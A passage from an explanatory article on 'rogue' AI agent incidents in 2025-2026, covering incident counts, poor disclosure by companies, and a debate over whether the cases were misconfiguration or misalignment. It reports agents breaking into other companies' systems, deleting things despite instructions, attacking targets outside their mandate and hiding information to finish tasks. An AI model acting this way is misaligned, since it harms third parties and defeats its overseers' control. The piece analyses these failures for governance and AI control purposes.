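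The totals vary even more. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. Manifold Security, another vendor, lists 59 between July 2025 and September 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands. That last figure includes tests as well as real use, and most of those incidents caused no known harm, so it mainly counts actions that an evaluator would object to. These totals can't be converted into rates because nobody has published how many tasks agents carried out without trouble.

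Manifold's most useful finding may be how little companies disclose. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the 59 incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. An outsider therefore couldn't be sure of the answers to the five questions above for about 45 of the 59.

The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days, so many incidents from late summer 2026 are probably still unknown. OpenAI, for example, has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

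### Misconfigured systems or rogue agents

Some people think these were failures of configuration and governance, and that "rogue agents" is the wrong description. Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren't flukes, they're patterns*, sees the breaches as a sign of a governance gap. Meta called its own case a misconfiguration. Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the software company Git in Sky, told Russian reporters that a ban which exists only in a conversation with a model imposes no technical restriction. An agent that has permission to delete something may do so.

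There are good reasons for this view. Narrower permissions would have prevented or limited all the everyday cases in the table. The agents also seem mostly to have been trying to finish their work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Configuration clearly matters if the right instructions and software can make such behaviour 100 times rarer.

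The main reply, from Transformer, is that models did things they shouldn't have, whether or not they had to escape first. Better tests wouldn't solve this, because agents in everyday use have internet access. A configuration error can explain how a model reached another company's systems, but not why it broke into them.

The reply is stronger for some cases than for others. The models that Irregular tested were told to hack something, so they may have been doing their job on the wrong target. The Hugging Face agents were told to use one particular weakness in one program, and recognised that the attack fell outside those instructions. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

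One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the piece, proposed a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information helped. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the agents safer. AI control is supposed to hold against an agent that works around its restrictions, whether it does so to get a high score or out of hostility.

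The two sides are partly talking about different things. Training mostly affects whether an agent attempts something harmful, and configuration mostly affects whether the attempt succeeds. A company that blames configuration is saying that it could have stopped the attempt, which is probably true in any single case. But it would have to configure every system correctly and keep the configurations correct as the systems change, and in 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported tests in which the configuration was wrong.
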